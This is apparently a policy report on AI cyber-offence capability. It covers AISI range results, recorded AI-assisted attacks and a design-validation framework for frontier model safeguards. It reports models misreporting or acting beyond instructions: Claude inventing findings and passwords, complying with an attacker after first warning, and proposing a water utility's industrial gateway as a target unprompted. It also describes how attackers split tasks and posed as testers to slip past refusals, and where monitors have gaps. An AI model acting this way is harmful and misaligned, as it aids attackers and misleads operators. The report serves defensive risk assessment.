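The estimate of 4.7 months is more robust than the later readings. Leaving out any one model changes it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's data on software tasks imply 4.2 months. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that old and new models remain comparable. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so this limit probably makes progress look slower than it is.

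The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying in December that it saw no evidence the acceleration would slow down. But AISI's tests are becoming poor at detecting a slowdown. If two models solve a range in every run, their success rates are the same, so they can be compared only on time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra was clearly better on those measures, costing about 40% as much as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than three months earlier.

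### Control systems

AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete it. The model got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure provided almost no evidence about its ability to attack control equipment. The newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts, the first time any model had done so.

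An attack on a power grid or chemical works is one of the likelier ways for a cyberattack to kill many people. Anterola and colleagues assumed that AI-assisted attempts to disrupt critical infrastructure would succeed only 0.2% of the time. Three completions in ten weaken the general argument that industrial systems are too specialised for current models. They don't refute the 0.2% figure, because a real attacker would also have to get in from outside and deal with the plant's staff and separate safety system.

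Cooling Tower is a single simulated site, and it was undefended. Plants differ in their equipment and physical processes, so success at one transfers less well than success against office software that thousands of companies share. Tests on several kinds of plant, with working safety systems, would be much better evidence.

### Finding unknown flaws

A cyber range tests whether a model can get through a network. To measure what it costs a model to find a zero-day, researchers have to let it search real software for unreported flaws.

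Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, according to TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive' for UK cyber security*. A similar search of Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6 had found 22. The model may not account for all of the twelvefold difference, because the two versions of Firefox weren't identical and Mozilla may not have searched equally hard both times. An attacker would also still have to turn a vulnerability into a working exploit. Even so, 271 is a large number of flaws for software that skilled people have examined for years.

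Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a more controlled comparison. Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol search for unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra succeeded at least twice as often as Sol at every difficulty level that either model could solve. The levels reflect what people find difficult, which is evidently only a rough guide to what models find difficult. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and Sol succeeded less often on the easy challenges than on the medium or hard ones. Neither model succeeded against the most secure systems in this test.

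Testing a model on flaws it already knows can overstate its ability. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench but only 39% on the version that OpenAI rebuilt with recent vulnerabilities, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model's launch. The newer vulnerabilities may also have been harder, but the lower score is still the better guide to how Astra would handle a newly discovered flaw.

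AISI has published one of the few figures for what it costs to find a new vulnerability. It had several frontier models search a shared computing system, and one found a previously unknown way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data. The attack combined five independent steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The model used under £150 of tokens to find it, and the whole project used less than £1,000.

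The cost of a discovery lies between the two figures. It is more than the lower one because an attacker who doesn't know which model or search will succeed also has to pay for the failures, and less than £1,000 because AISI spent some of that money comparing models. Neither figure can be fairly compared with the hundreds of thousands of pounds that zero-days sold for in 2016, because this weakness came from the way one system was set up. A buyer would pay far more for a flaw in software that millions of people use.

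Finding flaws cheaply helps defenders too, and Mozilla could fix the ones it found before attackers used them. Whoever acts on a flaw first has the advantage. A software maker has to write a patch and wait for customers to install it, and attackers can still exploit the flaw against any customer who hasn't.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The cheapest capable models are often open-weight, and users can remove their safeguards. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

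The estimate compares the release dates of models that performed similarly. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on AISI's short exercises as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the ranges, it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short exercises, a lag of five months.

DeepSeek's model did worse on The Last Ones, a cyber range, than the headline suggests. It fell short of Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading cyber model even at release, so DeepSeek's lag on long attacks was more than seven months. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short exercises, but long attacks are closer to what a criminal would want a model to do.

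| Model | Full-length run on The Last Ones | Average cost of a short exercise it always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17, compared with GLM-5.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50, compared with DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

For the short exercises, AISI compared each pair of models only on the ones both solved every time. DeepSeek's model was about 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 on these exercises. Its $1.19 price for a long run is less meaningful, because a run that stalls partway doesn't give an attacker control of the network. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and an attacker might pay more or less to run a model on other hardware.

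AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring. The first evidence was mixed. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, did better than GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But a joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put it significantly below the newest frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 also helped with exploits and attacks without objection.

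If a lag of four to seven months held for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, an open-weight equivalent would appear between January and April 2027. Criminals would then no longer have to get past identity checks, refusals or monitoring, which add costs that a test with the safeguards off can't measure.

### What the tests leave out

AISI called the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable for what the models could do on that range, since more computing, better tools or human guidance might have made them faster. But the results are not a reliable minimum for how often the models would succeed against real companies, because several features of the test made the attack easier.

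| Feature of the Zero Energy test | Effect compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| Nobody responded to alerts | Easier |
| The models started with access to internal systems | Easier |
| AISI had turned off some built-in Windows protections | Easier |
| The software had no patches from September 2026 or later | Easier than against an up-to-date company |
| The attack ended once the model had administrative control | Easier, since a real attacker still has to steal, disrupt or destroy something |
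| The safeguards were off | Easier than for an ordinary customer |
| The models had no internet access | Harder, since they couldn't look anything up |
| No human guided the models | Harder |
| The network had no real users and little old equipment | Mixed, since there was nobody to deceive and nobody to notice |

The missing defenders are probably the most important omission. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as on The Last Ones, and defenders have a 5% chance at each step of noticing the attacker and shutting them out. The attacker would get through unnoticed only 19% of the time. If every undetected run succeeded and each attempt cost $168, a success would cost about $870, still less than half the price of the human expert. (The 5% is invented.)

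However, an attacker who is caught can't simply repeat the attempt as a tester can, because the victim can close the way in, warn other organisations and help the police. A patient attacker might space out the steps to avoid notice, but would lose some of the model's speed. AISI's ranges don't penalise models for setting off alarms, so they can't show whether the models would be good at staying hidden.

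The starting point also matters. On Zero Energy, the models skipped the stage of breaking into the network. In Britain, 88% of incidents at large organisations began with flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or flaws in remote-access services, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that AISI will test future models from both outside and inside the network.

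An attacker who gets into only one network in twenty doesn't have to pay for twenty full runs, because the long and expensive part begins after entry. A test that leaves out the entry stage therefore distorts the computing cost of a completed attack less than it distorts the share of organisations an attacker could compromise. That share depends heavily on how well real networks are defended, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

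The Zero Energy results prompted NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), by Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy chief technology officer. Haigh wrote that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. That judgement depends as much on how well companies ordinarily protect their networks as on what AI can do, and the test results support it only indirectly.

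Haigh advised organisations to review any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier and to patch vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. Power stations usually can't patch that quickly, though offices often can. He also advised organisations to replace any internet-facing systems that nobody can patch or monitor, or take them offline, and to assume until then that an attacker may already be inside.

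## What recorded attacks show about the cost of attacks

Real attacks include much of what the tests leave out, such as live defenders and the work of choosing victims and getting paid. They are harder to measure, though, because hardly anyone sees a whole attack. An AI developer can read what an attacker typed but may not know what happened to the victim, while a security firm often knows what happened to the victim but not what the attacker typed.

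Four campaigns have detailed first-hand accounts. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describe two of them. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, uncovered the third, a theft of records from Mexican government agencies. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* and TrendAI's *Vibe Hacking* add evidence from two other security firms. TrendAI and Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, both investigated the fourth, a series of attacks on Brazilian financial firms.

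| Campaign | Targets | People | AI's share of the work | Result | Who vouches for the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, disclosed November 2025 | About 30 organisations | A Chinese state-sponsored group | 80–90% of tactical work | A handful of confirmed break-ins | Anthropic alone |
| Mexican government, December 2025 to February 2026 | Nine agencies in the fullest count | One person or a small group, still unidentified | No percentage, but most of the technical work | Reported theft of 195 million taxpayer records | Gambit, Dragos and TrendAI; Anthropic confirms the misuse |
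| Espionage, disclosed September 2026 | About 50 organisations | Chinese-speaking operators, including two undergraduates | No percentage | Three break-ins described, plus a stock of new exploits | Anthropic alone |
| Brazilian financial firms, 2026 | No count | Probably Portuguese speakers | No percentage | Theft of data from firms the reports don't name | TrendAI and Unit 42 |

### The espionage campaign of 2025

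In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its Claude model to attack technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group built software that broke each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to work for security firms testing defences.

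People still chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to using them. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and breaking in, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a victim's data, and the human spent five to twenty minutes.

Anthropic estimated that humans contributed 10–20% of the total effort. If people would otherwise have done Claude's share, the same team could run five to ten times as many operations. That multiple is probably too high, because Anthropic inferred Claude's share from the volume and speed of its activity, and some of that activity was wasted. Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally invented them, such as by claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

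### The theft from Mexican agencies

Gambit found the attacker's conversations with Claude in publicly accessible material online. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), Claude first warned the user about malicious intent, later complied, and ran thousands of commands on government networks. Gambit says the attacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the 195 million figure can't be a count of living taxpayers.

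Accounts of the attack differ. Gambit initially described one unknown Claude user, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* refers to a small group and nine agencies. TrendAI counted six government bodies breached between December 27 and January 4. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied one. The federal tax authority also dismissed the report, according to SC Media. OpenAI said its tools refused the attacker's requests, but Dragos found that OpenAI's models had processed collected data and written up the results in Spanish.

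Gambit also had a reason to want attention, since it published the research on the day it announced $61 million in funding. But other companies also looked into the attack, and it is well established that someone used Claude to break into Mexican government networks, though the amount stolen is less certain. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts, TrendAI read the attacker's conversations on an exposed server, and Dragos examined more than 350 files, mostly AI-written attack scripts.

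Dragos describes Claude as the main technical executor, and TrendAI describes it as an assistant whose operator interrupted and corrected it. Both descriptions can be true, because a person can steer an attack without writing any of the code. Claude wrote a 17,000-line toolkit based on publicly known techniques, and Dragos estimates that the attacker got in hours what would normally take days or weeks.

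### Students, a lone activist and an extortion group

The operators of the campaign against about 50 organisations in Anthropic's 2026 report were less obviously professional. Two were undergraduates at a Chinese university, but they weren't beginners. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job. They ran several lines of work in parallel, and some continued while they were away. A search for flaws in network equipment produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

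Anthropic describes successful thefts or break-ins at an education-technology company, a retailer and a Southeast Asian government agency. Three out of 50 is a success rate of 6%, but there may have been other successes.

A French-speaking activist working alone attacked 42 political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their suppliers, and got into at least 14. The campaign lasted a month and used access keys stolen from legitimate Claude customers, who paid for the computing.

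The same report covers suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, the attacker reached thousands of a provider's customers.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and says they aren't typical of misuse. They show what some attackers can now do, but not how often attackers who use AI succeed.

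### Attacks on Latin American financial firms

The evidence from Brazil is weaker. TrendAI noticed the campaign in April 2026 and inferred that the attackers used an AI agent because some of their scripts contained descriptions of the agent's reasoning. It couldn't identify the model. Unit 42 traced one intrusion to a phishing email in February and inferred AI use partly from file names. It saw the attackers try nine versions of the same tool in about two hours, probably because the earlier ones had failed to install. AI let the attackers retry quickly, but apparently didn't produce a working tool on the first attempt.

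Neither firm reports how much the victims lost. A separate operation targeted customers of Mexican banks and payment companies with malware that watched for banking activity and then pushed victims into telephone scams. Tarre (2026), in *Elastic finds AI-assisted banking fraud ring in Mexico*, reports that the security firm Elastic thinks a language model helped build much of this malware.

### What a break-in costs

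The most direct figure comes from a campaign in September and October 2026, in which a hacker aimed AI agents at more than 1,200 company websites and broke into over 100. Snorre Fagerland of the security firm NorForge estimated that the AI cost about $5,000 in total, or $50 per break-in. Reuters published his findings on October 19. The Romanian-language news report *Hackerul care a spart peste 100 de site-uri cu AI* and Newsbomb's Greek-language report *Κυβερνοεπιθέσεις με AI* relayed them.

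The $50 includes failed attempts but not the hacker's own time, though Newsbomb reports that he gave only limited instructions. Successful break-ins usually took about 23 hours. On AISI's hardest cyber range, the cheaper of the two successful models cost $168 per run, so an ordinary website can be cheaper to attack than a well-defended simulated network.

The damage also seems to have been small. The appliance maker SharkNinja said the attacker reached a separate site for product support. The farm machinery maker Deere saw no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information.

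### Who vouches for the evidence

Most of the evidence comes from AI developers and security firms. Developers control the usage logs and decide which cases to publish, and security firms sell protection against the attacks they describe. Their reports may still be accurate, but outsiders can rarely check them.

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tally, lists 289 attacks from January 2023 to November 17, 2026 in which someone stated or credibly suspected that attackers used AI. Its compilers grade 146 as confirmed, but a statement with evidence from the developer or main investigator can be enough for that grade. Of the 289 attacks, 57 have two or more independent publishers. AI assisted a human in 197 cases and ran the attack on its own in 25. The count rose from 80 in 2025 to 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026, though part of that rise may reflect more interest in reporting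 AI's role.

On November 13, 2026, the FBI warned that criminals had been using an open-source AI attack tool since at least August against banks, governments and other targets. The agency said the tool let people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026). Switzerland confirmed the first five attacks in the country that used AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026).

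The best-known official warning came earlier and was mainly a forecast. On June 22, 2026, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, said frontier AI would pose a greater risk than expected. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) quoted their warning that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". The headline's "months away" was already out of date for AI-assisted attacks in general, since the Mexican theft had ended in February. The agencies' advice to keep revising assumptions has held up better, because cyber range results improved so much between June and December.

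### No recorded attack has met the legal threshold

None of these attacks appears to have met the American states' threshold for catastrophic risk. No account reports a death or serious injury, and the money involved is far below $1 billion. For example, one intruder who stole data from a hotel-booking or financial-technology company sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it, at most 1/400 of that amount.

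The Mexican theft probably falls outside the definition too, since the agencies still have their data and a person supervised the model.

The break-in at the software provider is closer to what the laws describe, because one intrusion reached about 200 organisations and AI agents did nearly all the work. Losses would still have had to average more than $5 million per organisation to meet the laws' damage threshold, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests they were that large.

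### The argument from cheaper attacks to mass harm

The case for expecting mass harm therefore depends on what cheaper attacks will lead to. It has four premises:

1. AI cuts the labour needed for each attempt.
2. Labour was what limited attackers.
3. Defenders don't gain as much from AI as attackers do.
4. More or better attempts make a very large single incident more likely.

The recorded attacks support the first premise fairly well. One activist attacked 42 organisations, and Amazon reported that a small group used widely available AI tools to break into more than 600 firewall devices. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 and concluded that technical skill no longer separated high-risk attackers from low-risk ones.

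How much effort AI saves attackers is uncertain. Investigators may mostly notice and publish the impressive cases, and none of these reports compares the same attackers with and without AI. Attackers also waste effort on findings the AI invented and tools that don't work. Still, it would be surprising if AI saved no effort in campaigns where a person spent minutes supervising hours of work.

In NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, Nicholas Butts of Microsoft makes a different objection, that AI still isn't a better hacker than the best human. Even if that is true, the premise can hold, because a model can save labour by doing ordinary work quickly. Butts also says attackers use AI to increase the speed and scale of ransomware.

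### Whether labour was the limit

The second premise is weaker because attackers also need a way into a system, a way to make money from that access and a reason to attack. Cheap labour helps with some of these more than others.

TrendAI saw some AI-assisted attacks fail because the victims had secured their networks well and the agent found no way to move further. But gaining access also depends partly on how much work an attacker can do. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside, a task few criminals would have attempted by hand.

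Getting paid is harder to automate. Anthropic says AI lowers attackers' costs but leaves their potential payoffs largely unchanged, and that people still handle the money. But there is some evidence that AI-assisted attacks can move money directly. India's cyber security agency, CERT-In, warned in November 2026 that such attacks were abusing trusted business processes to trigger unauthorised payments, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026).

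Lower costs change which victims are worth attacking, even if the payoffs stay the same. In the $5,000 campaign, an attempt cost about $4 and roughly one in twelve succeeded, so the hacker would recover his AI costs if each break-in were worth $50. If a person's attempt had cost $400 (an invented figure) and succeeded equally often, each break-in would have had to be worth $4,800. In this example, AI makes it profitable to attack victims worth between $50 and $4,800, but these are small victims, and attacks on them don't lead directly to mass harm.

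The objection about motive matters more for mass harm. Most criminals want money, and killing people brings in no more of it while drawing a much larger police response. States that might want to cause a blackout often have skilled hackers already. AI would therefore make the most difference to people who want to do great damage but lack the skill, and nobody knows how many there are. The French-speaking activist had a political motive and used AI to do what would once have taken a team, but chose to expose people's data rather than destroy systems.

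*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), which Harvard's Belfer Center published on October 15, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. It also makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack, whether cyber, biological or chemical, may happen. The predictions describe the form of the attack and don't estimate how many people have the motive to carry one out. An attacker who only wanted destruction would not need to collect any money, though.

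### Who gains more, attackers or defenders

A serious objection to the third premise is that defenders use AI to find and fix flaws before anyone can exploit them. In October 2026 the US National Vulnerability Database recorded nearly 17,500 newly reported flaws, about four times as many as a year earlier, according to a Yahoo Finance count in International Business Times' *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026). The year's total had passed 100,000. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reported that in June FIRST, an association of security response teams, still expected about 66,000 for all of 2026.

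AI doesn't explain the whole increase, because there is also more software than before and some organisations have been adding old flaws to their records. But much of the increase comes from software makers examining their own products. Google's staff reported 401 of the 433 flaws fixed in one Chrome update, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). On October 13 Microsoft fixed 1,411 flaws, more than in all of 2025. Attackers were already exploiting only one of them (Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (2026)).

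The figures on exploitation are mixed. By July, the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws showed no increase for the year. But Google's threat researchers counted an average of 18 exploited flaws a month from January to August, up from 10.5 in 2025, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). They stressed that attackers had exploited only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. That percentage offers limited reassurance, because it can stay tiny while the number of exploited flaws rises by 70%.

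Google's count of exploited zero-days rose only from eight to eleven a month. If the monthly totals include those zero-days, the number of other exploited flaws nearly tripled, from about 2.5 to seven a month. So most of the increase came from flaws that software makers already knew about.

This fits with attackers' ability to locate a flaw from the patch that fixes it. The security firm Recorded Future says the average time attackers take to exploit a flaw fell from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 hours in 2026. Google also found at least one case in which AI turned a new patch into a working attack without human involvement.

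Help Net Security reports that AI can find more flaws than analysts can check and fix. FIRST, however, expects the workload to stay steady for organisations that only install patches, because the share of flaws needing urgent action hasn't changed. That share alone doesn't support the forecast, since a steady share of a growing total means more urgent flaws. Patching quickly also carries risks. The chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, said that unintended effects of patches and configuration changes had contributed to recent outages at large companies.

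AI can also make attacks either harder or easier to detect. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group that had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware and rebuild it until they no longer did. Google says current AI attack tools are fast but leave traces that make them easier to spot.

AI probably helps defenders most where one company can find a flaw, fix it and update everyone quickly, as with a browser or a cloud service. It helps attackers most against organisations that patch slowly, as many power plants and factories have to. The third premise is therefore doubtful for software in general but fairly strong for some of the targets where an attack could kill people.

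### Whether more attempts lead to a larger attack

More attempts would make a billion-dollar incident more likely if every attempt had some chance of causing one. If attackers made 1,000 attempts a year to break into important suppliers, and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing such an incident, the chance of at least one in a year would be about 1%. With 5,000 equally dangerous attempts, it would be about 5%.

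But if AI mainly adds attacks on smaller targets, the extra attempts will be less dangerous. If each of the extra 4,000 were a tenth as likely to cause a disaster, the yearly chance would rise only to about 1.4%. If the extra attempts were all on isolated websites like SharkNinja's support page, it would hardly rise at all. (These figures are also invented.)

Supply-chain attacks are the best counterargument, because compromising one small target can give an attacker access to many large ones. NotPetya spread from an accounting program, and the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates have used software providers to reach hundreds or thousands of customers. The affiliates stole data rather than destroying it as NotPetya did, but an attacker with similar access and a different motive might do much more damage.

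The main objection for attacks that kill is that an intruder needs to understand the physical plant. The Mexican campaign is a rare test of that objection. In January 2026 the attacker broke into the office network of the water utility serving Monterrey, with no apparent plan to attack its control systems. Claude recognised, without being told, that one server was a gateway to the industrial equipment, and suggested it as a target. It then studied the manufacturer's manuals and tried a large number of passwords, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

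Dragos concluded that the AI added no new ability to attack industrial equipment. However, the AI did make that equipment visible to someone who wasn't looking for it and apparently knew little about it. The attempt didn't get past a password, so it doesn't show whether Claude could have done harm after getting in. AISI's tests on a simulated plant are better evidence on that point.

The two successful Swiss attacks show that attackers using AI agents can break into infrastructure operators. Controlling an operator's machinery or defeating its safety systems takes further steps. On the public evidence, AI has made breaking in cheaper, but no recorded attacker has used it to complete those further steps.

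## What design validation would require before release

Before releasing a more capable model, a developer would want evidence that the model won't supply the steps that attackers in recorded cases haven't yet completed. Medical device makers have to produce comparable evidence under design controls, the rules for how they design and test a product.

### Verification and validation in device law

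In 1990, Congress authorised the FDA to add design controls to its manufacturing rules, and they took effect in 1997. Tartal's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, a training presentation for device makers, cites a study which found that adequate design controls might have prevented 44% of voluntary recalls between October 1983 and September 1989.

The current US rule took effect on February 2, 2026. It adopts ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers' quality systems, mainly to align US requirements with those of other regulators, according to FDA's *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024). eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024) applies the standard's design controls to every Class II and III device, and to any low-risk Class I device that software automates. A maker that breaks the rule faces regulatory action, and the law treats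 its device as adulterated.

Verification shows that a design meets its written requirements, and validation shows that the device suits its intended use. Tartal puts the difference as "I made the device correctly" and "I made the correct device". His example is a portable device for rescue crews that must weigh 3 pounds, give or take one. The maker verifies the weight by weighing the device on a calibrated scale. Because a device that meets the weight requirement could still be a nuisance to carry, the maker validates it by putting production units in the emergency bags of Coast Guard crews at several sites and asking the crews whether they can carry them.

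For both kinds of test, the maker has to document its methods, its statistical techniques and the result that counts as a pass. Validation has to use units that represent the finished product, and the maker has to complete it before release.

### No single use, and an opponent

This is hard to apply to a frontier model, which has no single intended use and whose developer forbids its dangerous uses. A developer would therefore have to validate the model against foreseeable misuse as well as ordinary use, and specify which attackers it considered, such as amateurs, ransomware groups or states.

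Unlike a device, an AI system's safeguards also face an opponent who adapts. An attacker who gets a refusal can reword the request, split it into harmless-looking parts or open another account. A safeguard's failure rate depends on how hard someone is trying to make it fail, so the rate means little unless the developer also states the attacker's skill, budget and time.

The finished product in this case is the whole service, including the model, its filters, its account checks and the tools it can use, so two services that run the same model can need different validation. A model may also attack something without anyone asking it to. OpenAI says its safeguards for Astra have to cover both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, and that unauthorised actions are a danger during development too.

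### From a hazard to a claim that can fail

A developer that wanted to offer the public a model about as capable as Astra would start its hazard analysis with the harm and work back to what the model would have to contribute. For Astra, OpenAI used three catastrophic scenarios: a self-spreading exploit against a widely used system, disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into international finance. For each, it asked whether the model reduces the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker needs, considering both small and well-funded operations. The analysis also covers users who combine permissible steps from several sessions or accounts, and attackers who take over a trusted customer's account.

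All three scenarios would be easier with a working exploit for a flaw nobody has reported. The developer could therefore make this safety claim:

*An attacker without vetted access, using the public service, gets a working exploit for an unreported flaw in well-protected software in fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts. An attempt is one sustained effort of up to 100 million tokens.*

ISO 13485 requires design inputs to be complete, unambiguous, testable and free of contradictions. Tartal's example of a faulty input is a draft weight requirement of 3 pounds plus or minus 1 kilogram. "The model won't provide meaningful help with cyberattacks" is worse, because nobody could say what result would disprove it. The claim above specifies the user, the forbidden result, the effort and the rate, so a single test campaign could disprove it.

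The claim also does not cover vetted customers, attacks that use known flaws or stolen passwords, or actions the model takes on its own initiative. Each of these would need its own claim. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers the last one most clearly, and a developer that tested only for misuse by people could miss it.

### Choosing the safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers, sorts safeguards into five types. Developers can remove dangerous knowledge from the model, train it to refuse, detect and block misuse as it happens, restrict who gets access, or help outsiders defend themselves. Removing knowledge is the least developed type, partly because defenders need most of the same knowledge.

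OpenAI put several layers on Astra:

- The model itself refuses forbidden requests, and refuses a wider range of them from accounts that OpenAI considers risky.
- A fast classifier looks for cyber content in every conversation and passes what it finds to a slower model, which decides whether to block the answer. For higher-risk uses, another classifier watches the model's internal activity and can pause an answer before the user sees it.
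- Automated and sometimes human reviewers examine suspicious accounts, which OpenAI can restrict or ban.
- A separate monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions, and can stop the task.

OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Other defenders could apply for Daybreak Blue, a programme that requires identity checks and stronger account security.

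Layers help because an attacker has to get past all of them. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), so 8.5% got through. If two more layers each stopped 97% of what reached them (an invented figure), the failure rate would be about 0.8 in 10,000, just low enough to meet the claim. This assumes that getting past one layer doesn't make it easier to get past the next. If the trick that defeated the refusals always defeated one of the other layers too, the rate would be about 26 in 10,000. OpenAI tries to avoid this problem in biology by training refusals separately from its classifiers.

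### Verification

The developer would next check each safeguard against its own specification. The developer would test whether the classifier catches the specified share of labelled test requests, whether the service blocks the answer before the user can read it, and whether an account without the required security settings gets standard access.

Known jailbreaks belong here too, because the right outcome is clear in advance. OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against Astra and found no material loss of protection. The 91.5% figure is also closer to verification than to validation. OpenAI tested the model without its other safeguards, using a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to break earlier versions. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model whose output OpenAI hadn't used in training, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned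 the test.

Device makers also have to check a product while it is connected to whatever it will be used with. For an AI service, this would mean checking it with every interface and tool. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions doesn't cover Astra in one older programming interface, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through a newer interface, the monitor can't link the steps into one sequence or pause the conversation. Neither gap is necessarily dangerous, but the service would fail verification if its specification required monitoring everywhere.

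Safeguards can also fail by blocking legitimate work. OpenAI measured how many defensive tasks Astra completed with and without Daybreak Blue access.

| Task | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a proof-of-concept exploit | 2.4% | 92% |
| Authorised attack exercises | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Daybreak Blue, Astra also completed every task in finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. The 2.4% is far above 1 in 10,000, so a claim about proof-of-concept exploits in general would have failed. A proof of concept for a known flaw in ordinary software is much less dangerous than an attack on an unreported flaw in a hardened system. This is a reason to write a narrow claim and test that claim.

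### How many trials it takes

Suppose the developer now runs the complete service against simulated attackers and sees no failures. That doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below some limit, the developer needs enough trials that a rate at the limit would have produced a clean result no more than 5% of the time:

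(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n. So 300 clean trials show that the rate is below about 1 in 100, and 3,000 show that it is below about 1 in 1,000. Supporting the claim of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. One failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials, and two raise it to about 63,000.

The developer is also likely to pass only if the true failure rate is far below the permitted rate. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, a test of 30,000 trials would have only a 22% chance of producing no failures. At 1 in 100,000, the chance would be 74%.

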